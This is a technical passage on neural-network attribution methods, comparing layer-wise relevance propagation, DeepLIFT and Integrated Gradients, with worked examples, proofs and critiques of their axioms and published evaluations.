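The setting α = 1, β = 0 gives the same scores as assigning the whole output to the first input. Bach and colleagues illustrate their conservation formula with α = β = 1/2 in their own notation. Without the bias, that setting gives $(1, 1)$ on this neuron, the same as an even split. The rules give different scores from the absurd methods on other neurons, but checking the total can't detect the difference.

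At ε = 100, the scores account for only 3% of the output, so most of the conservation is lost. Bach and colleagues still used this value, along with 0.01, on a trained ImageNet network. The heatmaps at ε = 100 were coarser and had fewer negative scores. Their explanation is that ε shrinks the shares most at neurons with small sums, and that these neurons probably produce many of the negative shares. They say they checked this on only a small number of images.

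### The basic rule is gradient × input

Bach and colleagues emphasise that LRP does not use derivatives and therefore applies even to neurons whose activation function has no derivative. But Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that LRP's basic rule gives exactly gradient × input in a ReLU network.

The proof works because the denominators cancel. The output neuron's relevance is $f(x)$, which is its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to itself, 1. Now suppose that every neuron $k$ in some layer has a relevance of this form, $R_k = a_k\,\partial f/\partial a_k$. If the neuron is on, its activation $a_k$ equals its sum $z_k$, so the two cancel when the rule divides by $z_k$:

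$$R_j = \sum_{k\ \text{on}} \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k}\; a_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j \sum_{k\ \text{on}} w_{jk}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_k} = a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

An inactive neuron has zero relevance and passes none down, and no gradient flows through it either. The relevances one layer down therefore have the same form, and repeating the step down to the pixels gives pixel $i$ the relevance $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. The result also holds with max pooling, since both methods send the signal to the position of the maximum. The proof assumes that the denominators include the biases, that ε is zero, and that the output is the class score before it is converted to a probability.

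The basic rule therefore has all the faults of gradient × input, including the near-zero scores for the fireboat photograph. In a ReLU network, a neuron's relevance shrinks with its sum, so the shares stay finite unless the derivative is huge. In the case above, where a neuron with a sum of 0.01 had a relevance of 1, the derivative would have to be 100. Shrikumar and colleagues note that computing gradient × input directly avoids the numerical problem. A large ε is then better understood as a filter that suppresses neurons with small sums.

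Ancona and colleagues extended the proof to other activation functions, showing that the ε-rule always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $g(z)/z$ replaces the slope of each activation function $g$. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are the same. The sigmoid equals 0.5 at $z = 0$, so the ratio is about 50 at $z = 0.01$, and only ε limits it as $z$ approaches zero. In their experiments, the ε-rule failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoids or with softplus, a smoothed ReLU. Bach and colleagues had found similar heatmaps for ReLU and tanh networks and concluded that LRP does not depend on the type of neuron, but both functions are zero at zero, which keeps the ratio bounded.

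The αβ-rule is not equivalent to gradient × input, and it can assign relevance to an input that has no local effect on the output. In the last section's network with three hidden neurons, $x_1$ has no effect on the output at or near $(1, 1)$. The basic rule gives the scores $(0, 1)$ at that point, but the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. Like guided backpropagation, this setting discards the path through which $x_1$ lowers the output.

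### DeepLIFT

The proof led Shrikumar and colleagues to conclude that LRP needed a different way of treating biases and flat regions. They described a first version of their alternative, DeepLIFT, in the 2016 paper. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje presented the later version in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017).

DeepLIFT explains the difference between the network's output on the given input and its output on a reference input that the user chooses. It runs the network on both inputs and records the difference $\Delta$ between each neuron's two values. The scores must sum to the difference in the output. Shrikumar and colleagues call this requirement "summation-to-delta", and it is the same as completeness.

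The method works backwards with multipliers, which are like derivatives over a finite step. The multiplier from one quantity to another is the first one's contribution to the change in the second, divided by its own change. For the weighted sum inside a neuron, the multiplier of each input is simply its weight. For the activation function, the "Rescale" rule uses the ratio of the two differences:

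$$m = \frac{\Delta a}{\Delta z}$$

DeepLIFT combines multipliers across layers as the chain rule combines derivatives, multiplying them along each path and adding the products over all paths. Each input's score is its multiplier times its difference from the reference.

With $(0, 0)$ as the reference for the example neuron, the sum rises from −1 to 2 and the activation from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is $2/3$. Multiplying the inputs' contributions to the sum, 4 and −1, by $2/3$ gives $(8/3, -2/3)$. These add up to 2, and the bias gets nothing because it is the same in both runs.

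The ratio fixes two faults of gradient × input. First, gradient × input scores jump when a ReLU switches on. For the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, the score of $x$ is 0 at $x = 9.99$ and 10.01 at $x = 10.01$, although the output rises by only 0.01. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 gives $x$ a score of 0.01 at $x = 10.01$. Second, gradient × input gives every input a score of zero where the function is flat. For example, $y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 as the inputs grow from zero and then stays at 1. At $(1, 1)$ the gradient is zero, and setting either input to zero on its own does not change the output. With the same reference, DeepLIFT gives each input a score of 0.5.

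Ancona and colleagues put DeepLIFT in the same form as the ε-rule, with $\Delta a/\Delta z$ in place of the slope. The two methods coincide if the network has no biases, the reference is zero, and the activation functions are zero at zero. They also note that the chain rule does not hold in general for such average slopes, so DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

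Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of reference input critical and say it depends on knowledge of the field. For handwritten digits they used an all-black image, because the background is black. For DNA they used either the average frequencies of the four bases or several shuffled copies of the sequence.

DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule was added to address a weakness in the Rescale rule. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At $(3, 2)$ with a reference of zero, Rescale gives $(0, 2)$, assigning everything to the smaller input, even though the output would be zero if either input were zero. Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients give the same result. RevealCancel treats the positive and negative changes inside each neuron separately. It averages what each change adds on its own and what it adds after the other, which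 is a Shapley value for two players. This gives $(1, 1)$ for the minimum and $(2.5, -0.5)$ for the example neuron.

Neither LRP nor DeepLIFT easily handles neurons that multiply their inputs together. Binder, Montavon and colleagues had to extend LRP to a common layer of this type in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016). Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need further rules because they contain many such products. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT gave no meaningful results on recurrent networks with multiplicative gates and no longer satisfied completeness, but they applied only the Rescale formula. The 2016 DeepLIFT paper has a separate rule for products, which splits the joint effect of two factors equally and preserves completeness.

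### The evidence at the time

Bach and colleagues tested LRP on handwritten digits, with pixel values from −1 for white to 1 for black. They flipped pixels by reversing the sign. The network's score for the correct digit fell quickly when they started with the highest-scoring pixels, and much more slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero. They also computed heatmaps for wrong classes. When they flipped the pixels in threes that counted against "8", the network eventually classified the threes as eights. Flipping the pixels in fours that counted against "9" raised the score for "9" only moderately, and the resulting images looked like a noisy blob on top of a stick.

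The heatmaps therefore depend on the class, unlike those from deconvolution or guided backpropagation. On photographs, they also differed from the output of an edge detector, since the strongly textured wallpaper behind a table lamp received only small scores.

The digit test is weaker evidence for LRP than it looks. Bach and colleagues computed the digit heatmaps using the basic rule without ε, and the flipping test used a ReLU network, so by the later proof these heatmaps were gradient × input. The test also favors gradient × input, because reversing the sign of a pixel changes it by $-2x_i$, which to first order changes the output by $-2x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, or minus twice the pixel's score. A steep initial fall in the output therefore nearly follows from the definition of the score, although later flips take the image far outside the range where the approximation holds.

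*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* reports a larger comparison by five of the six people who wrote the LRP paper. They compared LRP with the size of the gradient and with deconvolution on two networks that other researchers had trained, one to recognise ImageNet objects and the other to recognise scenes. They took 5,040 photographs each from ImageNet, MIT Places (the source of the scene network's training images) and SUN397, another set of scenes.

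They divided each photograph into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the regions by their heatmap scores. Starting with the highest, they replaced one region after another with random values and recorded the score of the predicted class after each step. They stopped after 100 regions, which cover 15.7% of the image, and repeated everything ten times to reduce the effect of chance. Their measure is the average fall in the score:

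$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A heatmap that ranks the important regions first makes the score fall early and so gets a large value.

LRP had the largest values on all three collections, with the ε-rule slightly ahead of the αβ-rule, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, ranking regions by the size of the gradient was worse than ranking them at random. The paper attributes this to the network having been trained on different photographs, which would make its gradients unreliable there. It reports these results as curves, without a table of values. The paper also compares the file sizes of the heatmaps, on the view that a good heatmap is sparse and so compresses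 well. As PNG files, the LRP heatmaps averaged 154 to 155 kB, against 164 to 167 kB for deconvolution and 177 to 183 kB for the gradient.

This is better evidence than a few selected pictures because the study used many images and a random baseline, and kept the LRP parameters from the earlier paper instead of tuning them for the test. The study also argues that the test does not favour LRP, since the test uses only the order of the regions and not conservation.

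The choice of competitors limits the conclusion. The size of a gradient measures sensitivity, so one would expect it to do worse at finding the pixels that support the current score. The comparison omitted gradient × input, which LRP with ε = 0.01 should nearly match in networks with only linear, ReLU and pooling layers. Some of LRP's lead may therefore come from multiplying by the input. Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to scrambling pixels also applies here.

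The 2017 DeepLIFT paper did include gradient × input in its comparison. Shrikumar and colleagues used each method to choose up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, whose removal should turn one handwritten digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3 or a 6. Removing the pixels chosen by DeepLIFT with RevealCancel changed the network's scores most. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient × input, and Shrikumar and colleagues inferred from this that flat regions and jumps are uncommon in networks trained on these digits. DeepLIFT did worse with Rescale than with RevealCancel, which suggests that its advantage on digits came from separating positive and negative changes, and that the comparison with a reference contributed little.

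Their other test used artificial DNA sequences containing the binding patterns of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. One of the network's tasks was to detect sequences with both. On this task, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 pattern a score of zero or less. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel and guided backpropagation multiplied by the input never did, but the latter gave TAL1 positive scores in a task that depended only on GATA1.

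### Choosing a rule by hand

Conservation and summation-to-delta are principles in the sense that their designers stated them in advance and anyone can check whether they hold, but the rules for dividing relevance have no comparable justification. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints and leave the choice of rule to "the appreciation of the user". They list the "heuristic nature" of their rules as an open question, and ask whether there is an analytical justification for making the shares proportional to the weighted activations.

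Researchers mostly gave practical reasons for particular settings. Samek and colleagues recommend α = 2 and β = 1 because these values produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps" and work well for many networks, but they add that no single LRP rule suits all models and datasets. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes heatmaps of tissue images that combine two rules within one network, with the ε-rule (ε = 1) in the final layer and the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers.

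DeepLIFT's users face the same decision. Shrikumar and colleagues got the best results on digits by using RevealCancel throughout the network, but on DNA they got less noise by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. After seeing the results, they gave a plausible explanation, that a convolutional neuron that stays off may be responding only to noise. For LRP, Montavon and colleagues did derive one setting, α = 1 and β = 0, by applying a Taylor expansion to each neuron of a ReLU network.

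## Integrated Gradients: from two axioms to a formula

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, described an early version of Integrated Gradients and tried to show by experiment that it was better than the plain gradient. They began with a photograph that Inception labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. The pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly above the camera and to its left. Either the network relied on those pixels, or the gradient was a poor guide to what it relied on. When they blacked out those parts of the picture, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, so they concluded that the gradient was a poor guide.

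They then compared Integrated Gradients with the gradient in three ways and had doubts about each. In 150 photographs, they blacked out the 5,000 pixels (a tenth of the image) that scored highest under each method. The network's score fell further with the pixels from Integrated Gradients, but blacked-out pictures, like scrambled ones, differ from the training data. In 82 of 100 photographs where people had drawn boxes around the object, Integrated Gradients placed a larger share of its scores inside the box than the gradient did. But a network may also use an object's surroundings, and for a cabbage butterfly, some of the highlighted pixels lay on a leaf. Finally, they looked at a large number of heatmaps, which they admitted was "prone to interpretation and cherry-picking".

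As with the dog and the lawn, the high scores on the leaf could come from a faulty method or from what the network had learned. Blacking out the leaf wouldn't show which, because it would only produce another unnatural picture. Sundararajan and colleagues claim in the 2017 paper that the axiomatic approach rules out errors that come from the attribution method. That claim is too strong, because a method could satisfy every axiom and still be wrong in a way the axioms don't cover.

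### Sensitivity(a)

Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero score for a feature that alone accounts for the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline.

The gradient fails this test on a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x), \qquad x' = 0, \quad x = 2$$

The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. Its slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient and gradient × input both give $x$ a score of zero, even though $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

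Sundararajan and colleagues found the same pattern as in the fireboat photograph when they dimmed thirty randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. In every one, the top label's score flattened near full brightness, even when its final value was well below 1. The scores before conversion to probabilities flattened too. The researchers suggested that an important feature's gradient becomes small only after the network has learned the feature well.

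Deconvolution and guided backpropagation break the axiom for a different reason. Take the network

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

with $(3, 0)$ as the baseline and $(3, 1)$ as the input. The output falls from 2 to 1, and only $x_2$ has changed. The backward signal that reaches $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ is −1. Both methods block negative signals at a ReLU, so $x_2$ gets a score of zero.

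### Implementation invariance

The second axiom requires two networks that give the same output for every input to have the same attributions, however different they are inside. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, which does not involve the network's internal details. Training can also produce different weights for the same function depending on the random starting point, and they think attributions should not depend on that chance difference. Someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its output might disagree, since two networks can reach the same output by different steps.

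The gradient satisfies this axiom because the derivative of a function does not depend on how one computes it. By the chain rule, multiplying derivatives layer by layer gives the same result as differentiating the whole function directly. DeepLIFT multiplies ratios of differences in the same way, but the chain rule does not generally hold for these ratios.

Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this by comparing the network $f$ above with a second network:

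$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks compute the same function. If $x_1$ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLUs are equal. If $x_1$ is less than 1, neither expression is positive, so both outputs are zero. The output is 1 at $(3, 1)$ and 0 at the reference $(0, 0)$.

In $f$, the outer neuron's sum rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1/2. DeepLIFT therefore halves the two contributions, 3 and −1, and returns $(1.5, -0.5)$. In $g$, the inner neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ has a sum that rises from −1 to 2 and an activation that rises from 0 to 2. Its ratio of 2/3 reduces the contribution of $x_1$ from 3 to 2. The outer neuron's sum and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1 and the result is $(2, -1)$. The scores differ because $f$ subtracts the threshold of 1 after combining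 the inputs, which scales down both scores, while $g$ subtracts the same threshold from $x_1$ alone.

The ratios multiply correctly when each quantity depends only on the one before it, because the differences in the middle cancel. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the failure with a formula of this form, so the two sides they call unequal are equal. The multiplication can fail only when several inputs meet at a neuron. On a straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 1)$, the outer neuron of $g$ is off for the first half, because $x_2$ lowers its sum below zero before $x_1$ passes its threshold and brings the sum back up. DeepLIFT compares only the two ends of the line, so it does not account for the drop and gives the neuron a ratio of 1 instead of 1/2.

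Sundararajan and colleagues report the same pair of results for layer-wise relevance propagation, but this depends on how one treats the bias:

| Method | Scores for $f$ at (3, 1) | Scores for $g$ at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, basic rule without the bias in the denominators | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
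| LRP, basic rule with the bias in the denominators | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

With the bias in the denominators, the basic rule equals gradient × input, so, like the gradient, it satisfies implementation invariance but fails sensitivity(a). The basic rule breaks one of the two axioms whether or not the denominators include the bias.

The αβ-rule also violates implementation invariance. Rewriting $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ leaves the function unchanged, but with α = 1 and β = 0 it changes the scores at $(1, 1)$ from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$.

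### The formula

Integrated Gradients keeps the true gradient, for the sake of implementation invariance, and takes from DeepLIFT the comparison with a baseline. It averages the gradient over the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and multiplies each feature's average by the amount the feature changed:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

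The gradient is taken at the baseline when $\alpha = 0$ and at the input when $\alpha = 1$. For a photograph with a black baseline, the points in between are dimmed copies of the photograph. The copies where the score is still rising contribute most, and those where it has leveled off contribute almost nothing.

For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the input change of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the total rise in the output.

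For the example neuron $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ with input $(2, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$, the sum inside the ReLU at the point $\alpha$ is $4\alpha - \alpha - 1 = 3\alpha - 1$. The neuron is on when $\alpha > 1/3$, which is two thirds of the line, and its gradient there is $(2, -1)$. The scores are

$$\Big(2 \cdot 2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3},\ \ 1 \cdot (-1) \cdot \tfrac{2}{3}\Big) = \Big(\tfrac{8}{3},\ -\tfrac{2}{3}\Big)$$

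and they sum to the output of 2. DeepLIFT gives the same scores. For a single neuron the two methods always agree, because the neuron's sum changes at a constant rate along the line, and the average slope of the activation function is then exactly DeepLIFT's ratio. In deeper networks, the sums can change at uneven rates, as in $g$, and the methods can differ. Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as an approximation of Integrated Gradients in a single step. Apart from the recurrent network on which DeepLIFT failed, the two were highly correlated in their experiments.

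The scores always add up to the change in the output, the property called completeness. To prove it, write the output along the line as a function of $\alpha$ alone, $\varphi(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$. By the chain rule,

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores. Integrating the left-hand side gives $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0) = F(x) - F(x')$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

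Sundararajan and colleagues assume that $F$ is differentiable almost everywhere, which holds for ReLU networks. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, assume instead that the derivatives exist almost everywhere along the path. The difference matters when the whole path lies on a kink. For example, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient where $x_1 = x_2$, which is true at every point on the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. Here the scores can depend on how the network implements the minimum. If the software treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero, the scores are $(1, 0)$ for $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $(0, 1)$ for $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$.

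Apart from such cases, Integrated Gradients satisfies both axioms. Implementation invariance holds because the formula uses only the gradients of the function. Sensitivity(a) holds because the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero for any feature that did not change. If only one feature changed, completeness then gives it the whole difference. Sundararajan and colleagues attribute this to completeness alone, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness is not enough for attribution methods in general. For example, a method that always assigns the whole difference to the first feature is complete, but it gives the second feature zero even when only the second feature has changed.

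The two axioms do not determine the formula. Splitting the difference in output evenly among all the pixels would be absurd, but it also satisfies both axioms and completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that other methods satisfy the two axioms, and they add further axioms to argue that theirs is the natural choice.

The gradients at dimmed copies of a picture may also be irrelevant to the prediction for the original. Sundararajan and colleagues speculate that scaling an input up from a suitable baseline switches on neurons one after another, so that the gradients along the way cover most of the events that contribute to the output. For photographs, they also presume that the training set contained some dark pictures. For molecules, the points in between describe fractions of atoms, which no training set contains. They reply that the network treats its inputs as continuous numbers,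 and that the values stay between zero and one. The network can therefore process such inputs, but it may not behave normally on them, so their objection to blacking out pixels applies to some extent to their own method.

### Computing it

In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

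Each point takes one gradient computation, which every deep-learning library provides, and the method requires no changes to the network or special rules for its layers. Sundararajan and colleagues considered this simplicity a major advantage over DeepLIFT and LRP. However, the method needs many backward passes, while DeepLIFT and LRP need only one.

With a baseline of zero and $m = 1$, the sum is gradient × input, which gives $(4, -1)$ for the example neuron. With $m = 10$, the neuron is on at seven of the ten points, so the scores are $(2.8, -0.7)$ and sum to 2.1. With $m = 50$, it is on at 34 points, so the scores are $(2.72, -0.68)$ and sum to 2.04, compared with the true value of 2.

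Sundararajan and colleagues found that between 20 and 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking whether the scores add up to roughly $F(x) - F(x')$, and increasing $m$ if they do not. Because this only checks the total, it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel out.

### The same formula in economics

Economists knew the formula long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In a cost-sharing problem, several people each demand an amount of something, and the total cost $F(x)$ of meeting their demands $x$ must be divided among them. One solution comes from a 1974 book by Aumann and Shapley on games with a continuum of tiny players. It increases all the demands in proportion from zero to their final size and charges each person for the extra cost caused by growth in their own demand. The resulting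 payments are equal to the Integrated Gradients attributions for $F$ with a baseline of zero.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) extended this from costs to changes in any known function. In one example, a firm buys goods abroad, and its spending is the product of the amount, price and exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values assigns 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, but spending rose by only 86. The Aumann–Shapley method averages the derivatives along the line and assigns about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

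The economics literature also supplied axioms. Sun and Sundararajan cite a theorem of Billera, Heath and Mirman, by which Aumann–Shapley is the only cost-sharing method with four properties:

- The shares for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of the shares for each.
- Someone whose demand does not affect the cost pays nothing.
- The units of measurement make no difference.
- If the cost depends only on the total demand, people pay in proportion to what they demand.

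But Lundstrom and colleagues point out that theorems about cost sharing do not automatically apply to networks. Costs start at zero and never fall when demand grows, whereas a network's output can start at any value and either rise or fall.

### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Another cost-sharing method, Shapley–Shubik, applies the ordinary Shapley value to the same problem. It changes the features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, records how much each change moves the output, and averages the results over all possible orders. Sun and Sundararajan relate this method to Aumann–Shapley by dividing every feature's change into many small steps and shuffling all the steps together. Nearly all the resulting routes stay close to the straight line from the baseline to the input, so for sufficiently regular functions, the average over the routes approaches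 the Aumann–Shapley result.

They also prove that the two methods agree if and only if the function is a sum of products, with each variable appearing at most once in each product, plus functions of single variables. The firm's spending has this form, so both methods give the same shares. A ReLU network generally doesn't, and the two methods differ even on the example neuron, where Shapley–Shubik gives $(2.5, -0.5)$, the same result as DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule.

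Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a function on which DeepLIFT's two rules also differ. At $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 0)$, because $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley–Shubik raises the features one at a time and averages over both orders. It gives $(1/2, 1/2)$, because the output increases only when the second of the two is raised, and each feature is raised second in one of the orders.

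Both answers are defensible. The attribution $(1, 0)$ makes sense because only $x_1$ limits the output, and $x_2$ could fall from 3 to 1 without any effect. But the output needs both features, which supports an even split. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. Both methods satisfy the two axioms, so the axioms can't be used to choose between them.

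The example also shows a weakness of Integrated Gradients. At $(1, 1.01)$ it gives the entire attribution to $x_1$, and at $(1.01, 1)$ it gives it all to $x_2$, while the Shapley–Shubik scores stay close to an even split. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which Integrated Gradients can be this sensitive to small changes in the input.

A more practical reason to choose Integrated Gradients is that it needs far less computation than Shapley–Shubik. Inception's input has 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels in three colours), so Shapley–Shubik would need that many runs of the network for a single order, and there are 150,528 factorial possible orders.

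### Applications

Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to networks for images, text and molecules. Most of their evidence consists of a few examples that look reasonable. In an English-to-German translation, the method attributed "und" mostly to "and" and "morgen" mostly to "morning". For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the scores in one retinal photograph were concentrated on visible lesions, negative inside them and positive around their edges. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the network focuses on the boundary of a lesion.

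A language-model example in the 2016 paper also shows what completeness adds. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307. Integrated Gradients assigned 0.6609 to "more", and the scores for all four words summed to 0.5322. The plain gradient for "more" was −0.0009, too small to relate to the prediction.

The method also revealed faults in networks. One network classified questions by the type of answer they required, and the scores showed that it used the name "charles" as evidence of a yes-or-no question, presumably because of a coincidence in the training data.

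The clearest case is a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, such as a protein. Several carbon atoms in one molecule had exactly the same score, 0.0043, although they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues examined the architecture and found that its single convolution layer did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, any two atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each kind, contributed identically. Examining the architecture thus confirmed what the scores had suggested, which is stronger evidence than a plausible heatmap. However, the plain gradient would probably also have been identical for atoms that the network treats identically, so this case does not show that Integrated Gradients is better than simpler methods.

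## What the axioms leave open: uniqueness, path and baseline

Sensitivity(a), implementation invariance and completeness still allow a method that splits the change in output evenly among all the pixels. To exclude such methods, Sundararajan and colleagues added three more axioms:

- **Dummy**, which they call sensitivity(b): a feature on which the function does not depend gets a score of zero.
- **Linearity**: the scores for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times the scores for $F$ plus $b$ times the scores for $G$. If a bank averages the outputs of two models, the attributions average too.
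- **Symmetry**: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have the same value in the input and the same value in the baseline, they get the same score.

The even split fails the dummy axiom, because it gives a share to pixels that the network ignores.

Sundararajan and colleagues then argued in two steps that Integrated Gradients is the natural choice. They claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that among path methods only the straight line preserves symmetry. A path method adds up the gradient along some path $\gamma$ that starts at the baseline and ends at the input:

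$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate how much the scores depend on the path. For the product $F = x_1x_2$ and a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ inside the unit square, the score of $x_1$ is the area under the path and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature 1/2, while a path along the bottom edge and then up the right-hand side gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ the whole output of 1.

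Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that Shapley–Shubik, which averages scores over many paths, also satisfies all of these axioms. Integrated Gradients could therefore be unique only among methods that use a single path.

### Detours satisfy the axioms too

The claim about path methods came from a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman. Like other cost-sharing theorems, it assumes that costs never fall as demand rises. It also assumes that costs vary smoothly and that no share is negative, but a ReLU network has kinks, and explaining its output requires negative scores.

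Lundstrom and colleagues show with a small example that the theorem does not carry over. The example again uses $F = x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$, input $(1,0)$ and a path that goes up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. The output stays at 0 on the first segment because $x_1$ is zero. On the second, $x_1$ raises the output to 1, and on the third, $x_2$ lowers it back to 0. The scores are therefore $(1, -1)$. They add up to the change in output, which is zero, and the method satisfies the other three axioms because every path method does.

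According to Friedman's theorem, the only methods that satisfy the axioms are averages of monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. In this example $x_2$ is zero at both ends, so it stays at zero on any monotone path. Both scores are then zero, and no average of such paths can produce $(1, -1)$. The cost-sharing theorem excludes the detour only because it assumes that shares are never negative.

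The claim might still hold if it covered all paths, including detours. Lundstrom and colleagues leave this as an open conjecture for paths of bounded length. Even if it is true, it would constrain the scores very little. For the same product at $(1,1)$, they use a path that goes clockwise around the unit square $n$ times before following the straight line, which gives scores of $(0.5 + n,\ 0.5 - n)$. With ten laps, the scores are $(10.5, -9.5)$ for an output of 1.

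Detours can also break sensitivity(a), although Sundararajan and colleagues say that all path methods satisfy it. For $F = x_1(x_2 - 1)$, the path from the baseline $(0,0)$ through $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ to the input $(1,0)$ gives scores of $(0, -1)$. Only $x_1$ differs between the baseline and the input, and the output falls from 0 to −1, yet $x_1$ gets a score of zero.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Suppose that moving any feature from its baseline value towards its input value never lowers the output, whatever values the other features take between their own baseline and input values. Then no feature may get a negative score. This requirement is hard to object to, since no feature lowers the output in this case.

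With this axiom, Friedman's theorem can be applied indirectly. One first shifts and flips the axes so that the baseline is zero and every feature increases. Adding a linear function with steep enough slopes then makes any smooth function non-decreasing, so Friedman's theorem applies to the sum. By linearity, one can then subtract the linear function's scores. A method therefore satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it averages attributions along monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues extend this to ReLU networks, as long as the paths do not run along the kinks. Integrated Gradients, Shapley–Shubik and infinitely many other methods meet these conditions.

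### Curved paths that preserve symmetry

The original argument for the straight line uses two features that start at the same value and end at the same value. If their values differ somewhere along the path, we can build a symmetric function that behaves like the product $x_1x_2$ on that stretch and is flat elsewhere. As in the picture with the areas, the two features then get different scores, which violates symmetry.

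Lerma and Lucas accept this argument but point out that it applies only to features with equal baseline values and equal input values. For any other pair, the symmetry axiom imposes no condition, so the path is free to bend. Their counterexample is a path from $(p_1,p_2)$ to $(q_1,q_2)$ whose first coordinate is

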